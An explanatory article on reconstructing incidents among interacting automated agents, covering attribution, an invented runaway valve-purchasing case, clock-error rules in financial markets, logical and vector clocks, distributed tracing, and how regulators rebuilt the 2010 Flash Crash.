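# Reconstructing incidents among many interacting automated agents

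## What it means to reconstruct an incident among automated agents

Reconstructing an incident means establishing what happened, in what order, and which events caused which others. Accident investigators have long done this with wreckage and witnesses. When an incident involves computer programs acting on one another, there are usually no witnesses, and investigators depend on the records the programs left behind. The US stock market crash of May 2010, which involved trading programs, required this kind of work. So did the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

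Attribution is narrower than reconstruction. It ties an action to the program that took it, the organisation running that program, and the person or body for whom the program acted. Investigators can reconstruct much of an incident without being able to attribute any of it. For example, a complete, correctly ordered list of payments may not show who wanted them made.

### Agents, operators and principals

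Many of these programs are now AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the loop as three steps: the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, and observes the result before it plans again. Each act is a tool call, a single request to outside software to do something such as run a command, fetch a page or place an order.

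A transcript is the stored sequence of an agent's inputs, tool calls and results, together with the text the model wrote leading up to each action (its written reasoning). In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and compared the disk before and after each task they gave it. In OpenClaw's transcripts, a tool call appears as two entries with a shared code. The first gives the tool and the exact request, and the second gives the result and whether the call failed.

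The operator is the organisation that runs an agent and controls its settings and permissions. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Often they are the same, but a company that hires another firm's agent to do its buying is a principal and not an operator. An operator can also start many copies of one agent, each with its own task and transcript, so "the purchasing agent did it" may not identify which copy acted.

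### Four questions

An inquiry has to establish what happened, who did it, why it happened, and who is accountable for it. These questions require different evidence, though they are easy to confuse.

Gruber and Hilgert want a factual record of what the agent did, and when, before anyone tries to explain it. They treat explanation as a separate, interpretive stage because it finds no new traces and only reasons about those already found. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) distinguish more sharply between kinds of claim and set a standard of proof for each in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for keeping evidence about groups of agents. A sealed record from one recorder outside the agents' reach supports only a description of what the recorder captured and some advice on repairs. To say that one event caused another, investigators must also rerun the episode with something changed and see whether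 the harm still follows. To name the person or company behind an agent, they need all of that plus agreement from independent recorders in separate organisations. HANSARD is not yet a working system, so nobody has tried these thresholds on a real case. The idea behind them still seems right, because an investigator who names a company based on one log may accuse the wrong one.

Sardianos and colleagues use "reconstruction" only for establishing what happened, while *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) uses it for establishing both what happened and why. The wider sense is more useful because people can't tell what to fix from a sequence of events without knowing what led to what.

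A record often answers one question about an incident but not the next. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives a simple example in which agent A hands a task to agent B. B uses a third party's add-on, which calls an outside service, and sensitive data comes back. The log includes B's call, but not A's request or the fact that the system chose the add-on at runtime. Investigators can see what happened and which agent did it, but not what led to it.

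A log may also identify the agent but not its principal. Reid and colleagues list three ways this can happen: several principals share one login, one agent serves several customers and nobody records which customer each task is for, or the operator never linked the agent to an accountable owner.

Determining why an incident happened is harder still, and even a perfect record may not provide the answer. A model that receives the same input twice may act differently the second time, so Gruber and Hilgert conclude that complete knowledge of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation. A model's written reasoning helps, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

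Who answers for an incident depends on law and contract as much as on evidence. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) defines accountability, for acts with legal consequences, as a reliable path, with due process, from an agent's action to a definite legal principal. Such a path can exist while the cause is still in dispute. Firms can agree beforehand that whoever owns a system, or approved its use, will answer for it. Reid and colleagues suggest doing so because a search for one decisive actor may fail. The fourth question can therefore sometimes be answered when the third cannot.

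### Two seconds, three logs

An invented case shows how the questions differ. A small pump manufacturer uses about 2,000 valves a month and has hired a procurement service to buy them. The service runs a purchasing agent, which has the manufacturer's instruction to keep valves in stock and to buy ahead when prices are rising. The valve supplier runs a pricing agent, which quotes the list price and adds €10 each time the same customer doubles a request within an hour, because a customer who does that is emptying the warehouse. A payment company runs a payment agent, which pays any invoice that comes from an approved supplier, matches an order and falls within the customer's credit limit.

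One afternoon the purchasing agent asks for a price on 2,000 valves. The pricing agent quotes €40 each, and the last price on file was €36. The purchasing agent treats this as a climbing price and asks for 4,000 instead. The pricing agent adds its €10. At €50 the price is plainly climbing, so the purchasing agent asks for 8,000 and gets a quote of €60, then for 16,000 at €70, then for 32,000 at €80, which is the supplier's entire stock. The purchasing agent orders them all, and the payment agent pays 1.85 seconds after the first request. The manufacturer needed one month's supply for €80,000 but has bought sixteen months' supply for €2.56 million, a loss it cannot survive.

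Each of the three operators kept a log.

| Log | What it holds | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent (procurement service) | Five requests with quantities, five prices received, one order, one payment request, from 14:02:07.10 to 14:02:08.95. A job number, but no customer name. No written reasoning. | Why the quantity kept doubling, why the price kept rising, and which of the service's customers the job was for |
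| Pricing agent (supplier) | Five prices sent to one customer account, each with the code of the pricing rule behind it, then one order for 32,000 valves. No quantities before the order. Clock 0.3 seconds slow. | Whether a person or a program was asking, how much it asked for each time, and why it kept coming back |
| Payment agent (payment company) | One payment of €2.56 million against a matching order number. A login that the manufacturer's finance office shares with the procurement service. | Which of the two asked for the payment, whether anyone at the manufacturer wanted it, and that any haggling came before it |

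The procurement service logged its request for 4,000 valves at 14:02:07.40. The supplier replied with a quote of €50, but its clock was slow, so it logged the quote at 14:02:07.25. Anyone comparing these first two logs would at first wrongly conclude that the supplier raised the price before anybody had asked for more valves, and so started the spiral.

Once an investigator corrects the clock and joins the logs, what happened is fairly clear, except for where the incident began. The price rise that set off the spiral, from €36 to €40, came from an ordinary change in the supplier's list the week before. Logs can't settle whether that change is part of the incident, and Sidhu and colleagues count the question of when an AI incident begins and ends among the field's open problems.

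The incident can be traced to the purchasing agent, but beyond that the records show only a job number and a shared login. There are several true explanations for why it happened, and none of them identifies a malfunction. Without the supplier's surcharge, the price would have stayed at €40 and the order would have stopped at 4,000 valves. If the purchasing agent had not doubled its requests, the manufacturer would have paid for 2,000. A limit on single payments would have stopped the money from going out.

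The manufacturer wrote a loose instruction, "buy ahead", which the service's agent turned into "double the order". To decide who is responsible, a court would want to see the contract between the manufacturer and the service, and a fuller log would be of only limited help.

### What changes when the agents interact

A person buying by telephone would have hung up at the third quote. Reid and colleagues list "agent throughput exceeding human review" among the standing risks of agent systems, and point out that when both sides of a deal are automated, the chance to step in may pass before a principal can act. By then the other side may have shipped goods or committed its own subcontractors, which the buyer cannot undo alone. A firm can require human approval for large orders, though this slows them down. The pace also leaves the investigator without witnesses, whose testimony fills gaps in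 the records in most inquiries, so a gap in the log may never be filled.

The records are also split among different holders. Even inside one company, each agent has its own transcript, and no single log holds the full chain of reasoning. Logs from different companies can't be linked unless someone has built a way to link them. Sardianos and colleagues name four likely holders in a realistic case: the model supplier, the maker of the software that coordinates the agents, the tool provider, and the firm that deployed the system. Ezell and colleagues add that developers and deployers usually hold the most informative records, such as prompts, written reasoning and notes of what changed between versions, while public incident databases draw largely on news reports and contain almost none of this.

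Harm can also result from actions that were each normal. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a search for the agent that caused an outcome can fail: the records may have gaps, they may be complete but bury the decisive step among thousands of others, or there may be no decisive step because many individually reasonable actions added up to the damage. Better record-keeping helps with the first two. In the third case, they argue, the outcome belongs to the participating agents together. In their example, a team of agents shares a daily allowance of paid requests to a service. Each agent uses the service freely whenever that helps its own task, so the allowance runs out early and every task stalls, including those of the agents that had used very little.

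Human organisations have long had bad results that many people contributed to but no one person decided. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a chain of command among people at least fixes who bears final responsibility, and that groups of agents lack even that, because the agent that assigns the work sees little of how the others reason, and the agents that do the work lack the wider picture. Reid and colleagues are less alarmed, and think that separation of duties, audit trails (records that let someone else later check who did what) and checks on suppliers all carry over from managing people. They regard as new the speed, the way one flaw repeats across identical copies of an agent, and the fact that dismissal and lawsuits do not deter software.

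Nobody in the valve case saw all of it, and the manufacturer, which bore the loss, saw only a debit on its account. No full record of the two seconds existed until someone assembled one, so there is no original to check it against. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 specialists to work out what reports of attacks on agents should contain, goes further and suggests that there may be no single truth of what happened, only different "realities" for the people and agents involved. That is a fair description of what the manufacturer meant by "climbing", but it is too strong for the sequence of events, because the €50 quote either left the supplier before the request for 4,000 arrived or did not.

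### The parts of the job

The work divides into six parts, and it is easiest to take them in order, though in practice investigators go back and forth.

Capture comes first because it must be in place before the incident. The procurement service stored no written reasoning, so investigators cannot recover it later. The important property at this stage is completeness, the share of the relevant events that the available records contain.

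Ordering means putting the entries in the sequence in which the events occurred. In the valve case, this requires someone to discover that the supplier's clock is offset from the reference time by 0.3 seconds.

Linking means joining entries that belong to one chain of events. The payment company's log carries the order number, so it is easy to link to the purchase. The five quotes are harder to link, because the supplier filed them under a customer account and the procurement service under a job number. A linking identifier, a code passed from each record to the next, would have connected them immediately.

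Establishing identity means tracing a login or an account to one running copy of an agent, then to its operator and its principal.

Integrity concerns whether anyone has altered the logs or removed entries. Each of the three companies has money at stake and had sole access to its own log until the manufacturer complained. Sardianos and colleagues build their whole design around the problem that "the record is produced by the suspects".

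Finding the cause depends on all the other parts of the reconstruction. With a trustworthy sequence of events, an investigator can rerun the two seconds several times without the supplier's €10 surcharge and see how often the order stops at 4,000 valves. A single rerun isn't enough because the purchasing agent may not behave the same way twice.

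## Putting events from different machines in order

In the valve case, the supplier's slow clock made its €50 quote look older than the request that prompted it. This problem arises when an investigator merges logs from machines whose clocks show different times. It is rare in a single machine's log, because one clock stamps every entry and any error shifts them all together.

### What two timestamps can settle

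The clock offset is the difference between a machine's clock and the reference time, usually Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). An investigator who knows the offset can correct the machine's timestamps. The supplier's clock was 0.3 seconds slow, so the quote it stamped 14:02:07.25 left at 14:02:07.55, 0.15 seconds after the request.

More often the investigator knows only that each clock may be wrong by up to some amount e in either direction. Suppose event A has the stamp a and event B has a later stamp b. A may have happened as late as a + e, and B as early as b − e, so A certainly came first only if b − a is greater than 2e. If the two clocks have different error limits, the sum of those limits replaces 2e.

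If each clock may be off by up to 50 milliseconds, two timestamps have to be more than 100 milliseconds apart to show which event came first. If A is stamped 30 milliseconds before B, it may have happened anywhere from 130 milliseconds before B to 70 milliseconds after it. This would rarely matter between two people, because nobody reads a price and responds to it within 100 milliseconds. But a program that reacts in 100 microseconds could act a thousand times in that period.

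Investigators can sometimes narrow the limit afterwards using messages that both sides logged. The procurement service sent its request for 4,000 valves at 14:02:07.40. Suppose it also logged the €50 quote arriving at 14:02:07.68. The quote must have left the supplier between those two moments, and the supplier stamped it 14:02:07.25, so the supplier's clock was between 0.15 and 0.43 seconds behind the service's. Each further quote gives another such range, and if both clocks ran steadily, the true difference lies in all of them.

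Clocks do not run steadily over longer periods. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, puts the error of a typical crystal-controlled clock at no more than about one part in a million, which allows 86 milliseconds of drift a day. A clock set exactly right could be out by 100 microseconds after 100 seconds and by 50 milliseconds after 14 hours.

### Clock rules in financial markets

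Financial market regulators have written these limits into law. US exchanges and brokers report their orders to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), whose rules set a tolerance for each reporting clock. *6820. Clock Synchronization* (2017), from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, requires brokers' clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of the atomic clock of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That tolerance includes the offset, the delay in receiving the time signal and any drift between corrections, so an investigator can use the 50 milliseconds directly as e.

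Exchanges have to keep far more accurate clocks. The CAT NMS Plan's *Standards for Self Reporting Deviations of Clock Synchronization Standards to FINRA CAT* (2020, last revised March 2025) gives their maximum deviation as 100 microseconds.

The EU introduced clock rules under MiFID II, its 2014 directive on financial markets. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017) justified them by authorities' need to "reconstruct all events relating to an order" in accurate sequence, including across several trading venues. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) replaced that regulation on 2 March 2026 and kept the 100-microsecond limit on clock error for high-frequency traders.

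| Whose clock | Largest permitted error | Gap needed to order events from two such clocks |
|---|---|---|
| US exchange, electronic orders | 100 microseconds | More than 200 microseconds |
| US broker, electronic orders | 50 milliseconds | More than 100 milliseconds |
| US exchange or broker, manual orders | 1 second | More than 2 seconds |
| EU trading venue that takes 1 millisecond or less to process and acknowledge an order | 100 microseconds | More than 200 microseconds |
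| EU trading venue that takes longer | 1 millisecond | More than 2 milliseconds |
| EU high-frequency trader | 100 microseconds | More than 200 microseconds |
| EU trader dealing by voice | 1 second | More than 2 seconds |

The old European table also had a row that set a one-millisecond limit for all other trading. The new table omits that row, so it no longer gives a separate figure for automated trading that is not high-frequency.

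When investigators compare timestamps from a US broker and an exchange, nearly all of the possible clock error comes from the broker. The two limits add up to 50.1 milliseconds, and a perfect exchange clock would reduce that by only 0.1 milliseconds. WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* reported doubts within the industry about whether this mismatch would allow accurate data. The broker's 50-millisecond limit was a compromise. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-47* (2014), which proposed it, called it the best option for monitoring high-frequency trading but acknowledged that firms might find 100 or 200 milliseconds less burdensome. The previous limit was one second, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-23* (2016).

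A clock may also exceed its tolerance without the regulator hearing of it. Under the CAT NMS Plan, a broker has to report a clock that drifts by 100 milliseconds, or one that leaves its tolerance ten times in 24 hours. A clock that is 80 milliseconds out nine times in a day breaks the rule, but the broker doesn't have to report it. An exchange only has to report a drift that lasts at least a second, which is time for 10,000 reactions at 100 microseconds each. An investigator should therefore ask for the broker's own synchronisation log, which FINRA requires it to keep for five years and which should note every breach, reported or not. The log may also show that a clock was only 2 milliseconds out that day, in which case the investigator can order events whose timestamps are much closer together.

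A clock can record time in steps much smaller than its error. European high-frequency traders must now record time in steps of 0.1 microseconds, down from one microsecond under the old standard, according to the European Commission. Their clocks may still be off by up to 100 microseconds. The finer steps help separate events stamped by the same clock, but if two firms' timestamps differ by 5 microseconds, they still do not show which firm acted first. The best remedy, where available, is to use a single clock that recorded both events. If both firms' orders reached the same exchange, the exchange's log gives the order in which they arrived, but not the order in which the firms sent them.

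Even perfectly accurate timestamps can be misleading if nobody knows which event they record. One system may stamp a message when it reaches the building, and another only after processing it. The European Commission therefore requires trading venues and their members to identify the exact point at which they apply a timestamp and to show that this point stays the same.

None of these rules would have applied to the valve supplier. If nobody has checked the clocks, an investigator may not even have a value for e.

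### Ordering events without clocks

The supplier could not have answered a request before receiving it. That fact alone puts the request for 4,000 valves before the €50 quote, whatever the clocks say. Lamport built a general method on this kind of reasoning. It treats each machine as a "process", a sequence of events in a known order, and defines a relation, happens-before, by three conditions:

1. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happens before the later one.
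2. The sending of a message happens before its receipt.
3. If A happens before B, and B happens before C, then A happens before C.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if neither happens before the other. Concurrent events may be an hour apart by the clock, but no chain of messages connects them, so neither could have influenced the other through the system. In a later note on the paper, Lamport traced the idea to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first but always agree on which could have affected which.

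Machines can keep track of this relation with counters instead of physical clocks. In Lamport's scheme, each machine has one counter, called its logical clock, and raises it between any two successive events. Every message carries the sender's current count. A machine that receives a message sets its counter higher than both its current value and the count in the message, usually by taking the larger of the two and adding one.

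These rules guarantee that if A happens before B, A has the lower count. But a lower count doesn't prove that A happened before B, because the two events may be concurrent and A's machine may simply have counted fewer events. Lamport shows how to turn the counts into one complete list by breaking ties with an arbitrary ranking of the machines. This list is useful for running a computer system, where the machines only need to use the same order. It is dangerous in an inquiry because the events determine only the happens-before relation, and a different but equally valid set of counters can put concurrent events in a different order.

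Vector clocks recover the missing information. *Who invented vector clocks?* credits them to Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern, who apparently worked independently in the late 1980s. Each machine keeps a list of counters, one for every machine in the system, all starting at zero. The update rules are:

- Before each of its own events, a machine adds one to its own entry.
- When it sends a message, it attaches the whole list.
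- When it receives a message, it compares the two lists entry by entry, keeps the larger number each time, and adds one to its own entry for the receipt.

Event A happens before event B exactly when no number in A's list exceeds the matching number in B's and at least one is smaller. If each list has at least one number larger than the matching number in the other, the events are concurrent.

A simplified, hypothetical version of the valve case shows the difference. It has one quote and one payment, and the payment company also raises the manufacturer's credit limit that afternoon. The entries in each vector below stand for the machines of the purchasing agent, the supplier and the payment company, in that order.

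| Event | Machine | Logical clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent sends a request | Purchasing | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Pricing agent receives it | Supplier | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Pricing agent sends a quote | Supplier | 3 | (1, 2, 0) |
| Purchasing agent receives the quote | Purchasing | 4 | (2, 2, 0) |
| Purchasing agent asks for payment | Purchasing | 5 | (3, 2, 0) |
| Payment company raises the credit limit | Payment | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
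| Payment agent receives the payment request | Payment | 6 | (3, 2, 2) |

An investigator might want to know whether the supplier quoted a high price because it had learned of the new credit limit. The limit has the vector (0, 0, 1) and the quote has (1, 2, 0). Each vector has an entry larger than the other's, so the two events are concurrent, and no message in these records could have told the supplier about the limit. The logical clocks alone would not show this, because they give the limit a 1 and the quote a 3, which is also the order they would have if the limit had influenced the quote. The receipt of the payment request has the vector (3, 2, 2), which is at least as large as (0, 0, 1) in every entry, so the higher limit could have affected whether the payment went through.

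This precision makes messages larger, since with a thousand agents every message has to carry a thousand numbers. Raynal and Singhal (1996) also describe matrix clocks, which replace the list with a table and need even more space. Companies that trade with each other seldom maintain either kind of clock. An investigator can still work out the same relation afterwards if the logs show the order of events on each machine and each message sent can be matched with its receipt.

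The assumption that each process is a simple sequence does not always hold for AI agents. If an agent makes three tool calls at once, its log must list them in some order, even though the second call did not depend on the first. An investigator who applies the first condition mechanically would infer an influence that could not have existed. It is better to treat each parallel call as its own process, which splits off from the agent and rejoins it when the result comes back.

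### What happens-before cannot show

If somebody at the payment company had telephoned the supplier about the new credit limit, the vectors would be the same, but the conclusion that the supplier could not have known would be wrong. Lamport gives a similar example, in which a person enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The system may well put the second request first, and no method that looks only at events inside the system can guarantee the correct order.

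For AI agents, the equivalent of the telephone is any place where one agent can leave something for another to read, such as a shared folder or a public web page. If an agent reads a price from a page that a second agent has just changed, the second agent has influenced the first without sending it a message. The page's host may have logged both the change and the visit, and if so, adding that log to the others would restore the link. Calling two events "concurrent" therefore means only that the available records show no path between them, and the finding could be wrong if records are missing.

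Lamport offers two solutions. The caller can pass on the first request's timestamp and the friend can ask for a later one, which makes people responsible for the correct order. Or the system can use physical clocks that agree closely enough to order the two requests correctly. Clocks within 50 milliseconds of UTC can order requests linked by a telephone call, which takes seconds, but they aren't accurate enough for two programs in one data centre that share a file, where a change can pass from one to the other in under a millisecond.

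The relation also shows only that an influence was possible. In the table, the receipt of the quote happens before the payment request, and the quote did influence the request. But if the supplier had sent a Christmas greeting in between, its receipt would also happen before the request. After a few hours of work, an agent has received thousands of items, all of which happen before whatever it does next. If the records are complete, happens-before is useful for ruling out influences, but it does little to identify which of the remaining items made a difference. That takes other methods, such as replaying the episode without one of the items.

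### Passing an identifier with each request

To use any of this, investigators must be able to match each message received with the record of its sending. Large software systems solve this problem with distributed tracing. The first program to handle a request gives it a random identifier, and every program that does part of the work passes the identifier on and writes it in its own records. Investigators can then search for the identifier to find all the records from that request.

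The records in a trace are called spans. Each span covers one piece of work and records its start time, its end time, its own code and the code of its parent, which is the span for the work that led to the request. The top span has no parent. In the valve case, the top span might cover the whole purchasing job, with a child span for each price request. Each price request would have a child span on the supplier's machine for working out the quote. Software can follow the parent codes to draw the whole job as a tree, even if the machines' clocks disagree.

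Google was an early large-scale user of the method. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built to find out why requests that passed through many machines were slow. Google put the tracing code into a few libraries that nearly all its programs already shared, so most programmers did not have to add anything. Dapper handles clock offset in the same way as the €50 quote example above. A server cannot receive a request before the client sends it, and the client cannot receive the reply before the server sends it, so the server's work must fall between the client's sending the request and receiving the reply.

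Dapper's designers wanted to study performance, not investigate accidents. To save computing power, the first version in general use recorded only about one request in 1,024. A fault that slows down thousands of requests will still show up in such a sample, but an incident that happens once will probably be missing. Sampling remains common, so a company can have tracing on every machine and still have no record of the incident it needs to investigate.

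Dapper worked because one company controlled all the machines. Between companies, the programs need a common format, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has published one called Trace Context. It adds a line named "traceparent" to a web request, with four parts:

- a version number;
- a trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, which stays the same along the whole chain;
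- a parent identifier of 16 digits, which each participating program replaces with the code of its own span;
- a set of flags, one of which tells the next program that the sender may have recorded its part.

A second line, "tracestate", lets makers of tracing software add their own data. W3C made the first version of the format a full Recommendation in 2020. A second version, which reached the candidate stage in 2024, adds a flag showing that the identifier was randomly generated. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that also defines fields for AI agents, uses the format by default.

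The chain stays intact only if every party on the route cooperates. Suppose the supplier's pricing agent asks a warehouse for its stock level before quoting. If the supplier's software drops the traceparent line, the warehouse starts a new trace with a new identifier, and nothing in its records leads back to the procurement service. If the software passes the line on unchanged without recording a span, the identifier is preserved, but the warehouse appears to have dealt directly with the purchasing agent, and the supplier is missing from the tree. If the supplier records its spans and updates the line correctly but does not share the spans, the warehouse's record refers to a parent span that the investigator cannot find.

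The W3C standard allows a program at the entrance to a secure network to drop the incoming identifier and start a new trace, because an outsider who controls the header carrying the identifier could use it to overload the tracing system. A company that does this can still link the two traces by recording the old identifier next to the new one, which adds almost no overhead.

Without such a note, the investigator has to match the requests by time and content. If the supplier handles 400 requests a second and each clock may be wrong by 50 milliseconds, the matching entry could be anywhere in a 200-millisecond window containing about 80 requests. An order number logged by both companies would identify the right one, but the quotes in the valve case came before there was an order.

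## How investigators rebuilt the 2010 Flash Crash and later market breaks

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5% in five minutes and recovered over the next ten. During the recovery, the prices of hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed, some to a cent, before they too rebounded. The event became known as the Flash Crash. Staff at two regulators investigated it: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. They published a joint report on 1 October. Its sequence of events has held up well, but people with access to much of the same data still disagree about the cause.

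### Assembling the record

Prices were the easy part of the crash to reconstruct. The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) only twelve days after it. By then, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC had analysed the price, time and volume of trades in 19 billion shares, and the best prices on each exchange for more than 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day.

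To find out whether buyers had disappeared, the staff needed the order books, which list every offer to buy or sell waiting at each price, not just those at the best price. The total number waiting is called the depth of the market. When depth is low, even a modest order can move the price a long way, because it uses up the offers at one price and moves on to the next.

The CFTC obtained the order books for futures in a few weeks, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser about how the staff did the work. The most important futures contract, the E-mini, tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades on a single electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. Shares, however, trade on many exchanges and private venues, and each exchange had its own formats, conventions and databases. A dedicated SEC team began collecting the exchanges'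 order books in June and did not have them in one database until mid-August.

The SEC wanted a record of every order on every venue, including who submitted it, how it was routed and what became of it, but none existed. Even matching a trade with the quote in force at the time was difficult, and specialists at the firms supplying the data warned that nobody could reconstruct the day to the millisecond. The staff therefore grouped most of the share data by minute. Berman accepted that they may have missed brief events within a minute, but thought the minute-level data was enough to follow the supply of buyers and sellers. The SEC had proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail that May, and Berman said that with one in place the speech could have come a few months earlier.

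The E-mini records were much easier to put in order. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses the exchange's file of completed trades, which lists the buyer's and seller's accounts, price, quantity and time for each trade. Times are recorded only to the nearest second, but a sequence number gives the order of trades within each second.

Differences in time zones make the reported times easy to misread. CME Group's records use Central Time, an hour behind New York, so the low logged at 13:45:28 appears in the joint report as 2:45:28 p.m. When quoting the report, Kirilenko and colleagues add "CT" to its starting time of 2:32 p.m., which would put the start an hour too late, but their calculations use the correct time, 13:32.

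Through the summer, teams of 20 or more SEC employees also interviewed trading firms, brokers, funds and exchanges, holding up to three or four interviews a day. The staff expected to hear a lot about rules that had slowed trading on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), and about other exchanges that had stopped sending orders to its sister exchange, Arca. Most firms said that neither had caused them much trouble. They had pulled back because they had reached their own risk limits, or because prices were moving so fast that they suspected their data was wrong. An order log could have shown that these firms stopped quoting, but not that they suspected their data.

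### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

The joint report begins with a mutual fund company's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The sale started at 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, when fears about European government debt had already unsettled the market. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, it had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using both manual orders and programs that took account of price and time.

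High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and rarely hold much for long, were among the first buyers. They soon began to sell what they had bought, often to one another, which increased the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The selling program set its rate according to volume. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, it would try to sell 1,800 a minute. If the high-frequency firms then traded the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 60,000, the program would raise its rate to 5,400, although there were no more real buyers than before.

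| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Offers to buy about 100,000 E-mini contracts are waiting in the order book |
| 2:32 p.m. | The selling program starts, with fewer than 50,000 contracts of buy orders left |
| 2:40 | Buy orders are down to about 15,000 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts that they bought earlier |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
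| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are below 1,050 contracts, and the exchange's automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble shares reach their low of $39.37 |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture shares trade at one cent |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the fall |

Traders could not have seen most of this decline in buy orders. Berman explains that the number of orders near the current price stayed stable and the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow while the rest of the order book emptied. The CFTC found the shortage only by analysing the full book.

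The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between related products. They bought the cheaper E-mini and sold either SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500, or the shares themselves. After 2:45, many of the firms that normally buy shares had withdrawn, and sell orders found almost no buyers. Some traded at "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a cent that market makers had posted without expecting anyone to use them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

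This sequence ruled out an early theory that a mistyped order for Procter & Gamble shares had set off the crash. The futures market was already falling when those shares plunged, and the low that CME Group lists for them in its paper on the incident came 107 seconds after the futures' low. The minute-by-minute data also showed that buyers became scarce in futures before they did in shares.

### Was one sale enough?

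Nobody disputes who placed the big order. According to CME Group, more than 250 firms and 8,300 accounts were active in the E-mini in the hour around the crash, and the exchange could see what each had sold. The joint report did not name the seller, but within days of the crash a Reuters story carried by NBC5 had identified it from an internal exchange document as the money manager Waddell & Reed. In a statement that appears in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said its portfolio managers had feared that the European crisis would reach the United States and believed that the market could normally absorb trades of this size with ease. The investigators therefore had the operator, the principals (the funds) and the motive, but they still had to determine how much the sale had contributed to the crash.

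People drew different conclusions from the joint report on the day it appeared. CNNMoney's headline was *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In a statement titled *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) took the report to mean that there was "no one culprit", because the market had been nervous all day and buyers were already scarce when the sale began.

CME Group (2010) replied the same day with figures from its trading records. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume, and the seller sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell most steeply, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. CME Group inferred that the sale was an ordinary hedge and that the wider market mood, evident well before the sale, was more important.

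The staff already knew most of this. In May they had thought it premature to give the sale a leading role because half of it came after 2:45. Berman said they changed their minds when the CFTC analysed second by second how other traders had responded. On this account, the sale had a delayed effect because it used up the buying capacity of the firms that would normally have bought, so its share of trading at the worst moment is a poor measure of its effect.

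The account-level data lends this answer some support. Volume counts a contract each time it changes hands, so 1.3% of volume can still be a large amount for somebody to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Between 2:32 and the low, investors reducing their holdings sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000 in almost the same period. Without it, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced if everyone else had traded exactly as they did. But they probably would not have, because traders react to one another, and a nervous fund might have sold more if the program had not been selling too.

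CME Group's position also became harder to follow over time. CME Group (2015) said it had concluded, "along with regulators", that the futures market did not cause the crash. This fits poorly with the joint report, whose account starts with a futures order.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people suspected the high-frequency firms. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this suspicion using records of more than 15,000 E-mini accounts from 3 to 6 May. They classified accounts by behaviour because traders in this market have no official labels. An account counted as an intermediary if, on the three days before the crash, it traded regularly but kept its holdings small relative to its volume. They labelled the 16 most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". Because these groups were based on earlier behaviour, the events of 6 May could not affect which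 accounts were in each.

The researchers then compared each group's holdings with price changes, second by second. For the High Frequency Traders, the relationship was much the same while prices were collapsing as on the three ordinary days, but for the Market Makers it changed. They inferred that the High Frequency Traders did not switch to a new, destructive way of trading, and that all the intermediaries together had too little capacity to absorb the sale.

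The firms could have done harm even though their trading pattern didn't change. A program may follow the same rule every day and do damage only when other buyers are missing, much as the supplier's surcharge did in the valve case. High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the trading pause, and prices fell considerably further as they sold. Kirilenko and colleagues present their comparison "without making causal inferences" because holdings and prices affect each other.

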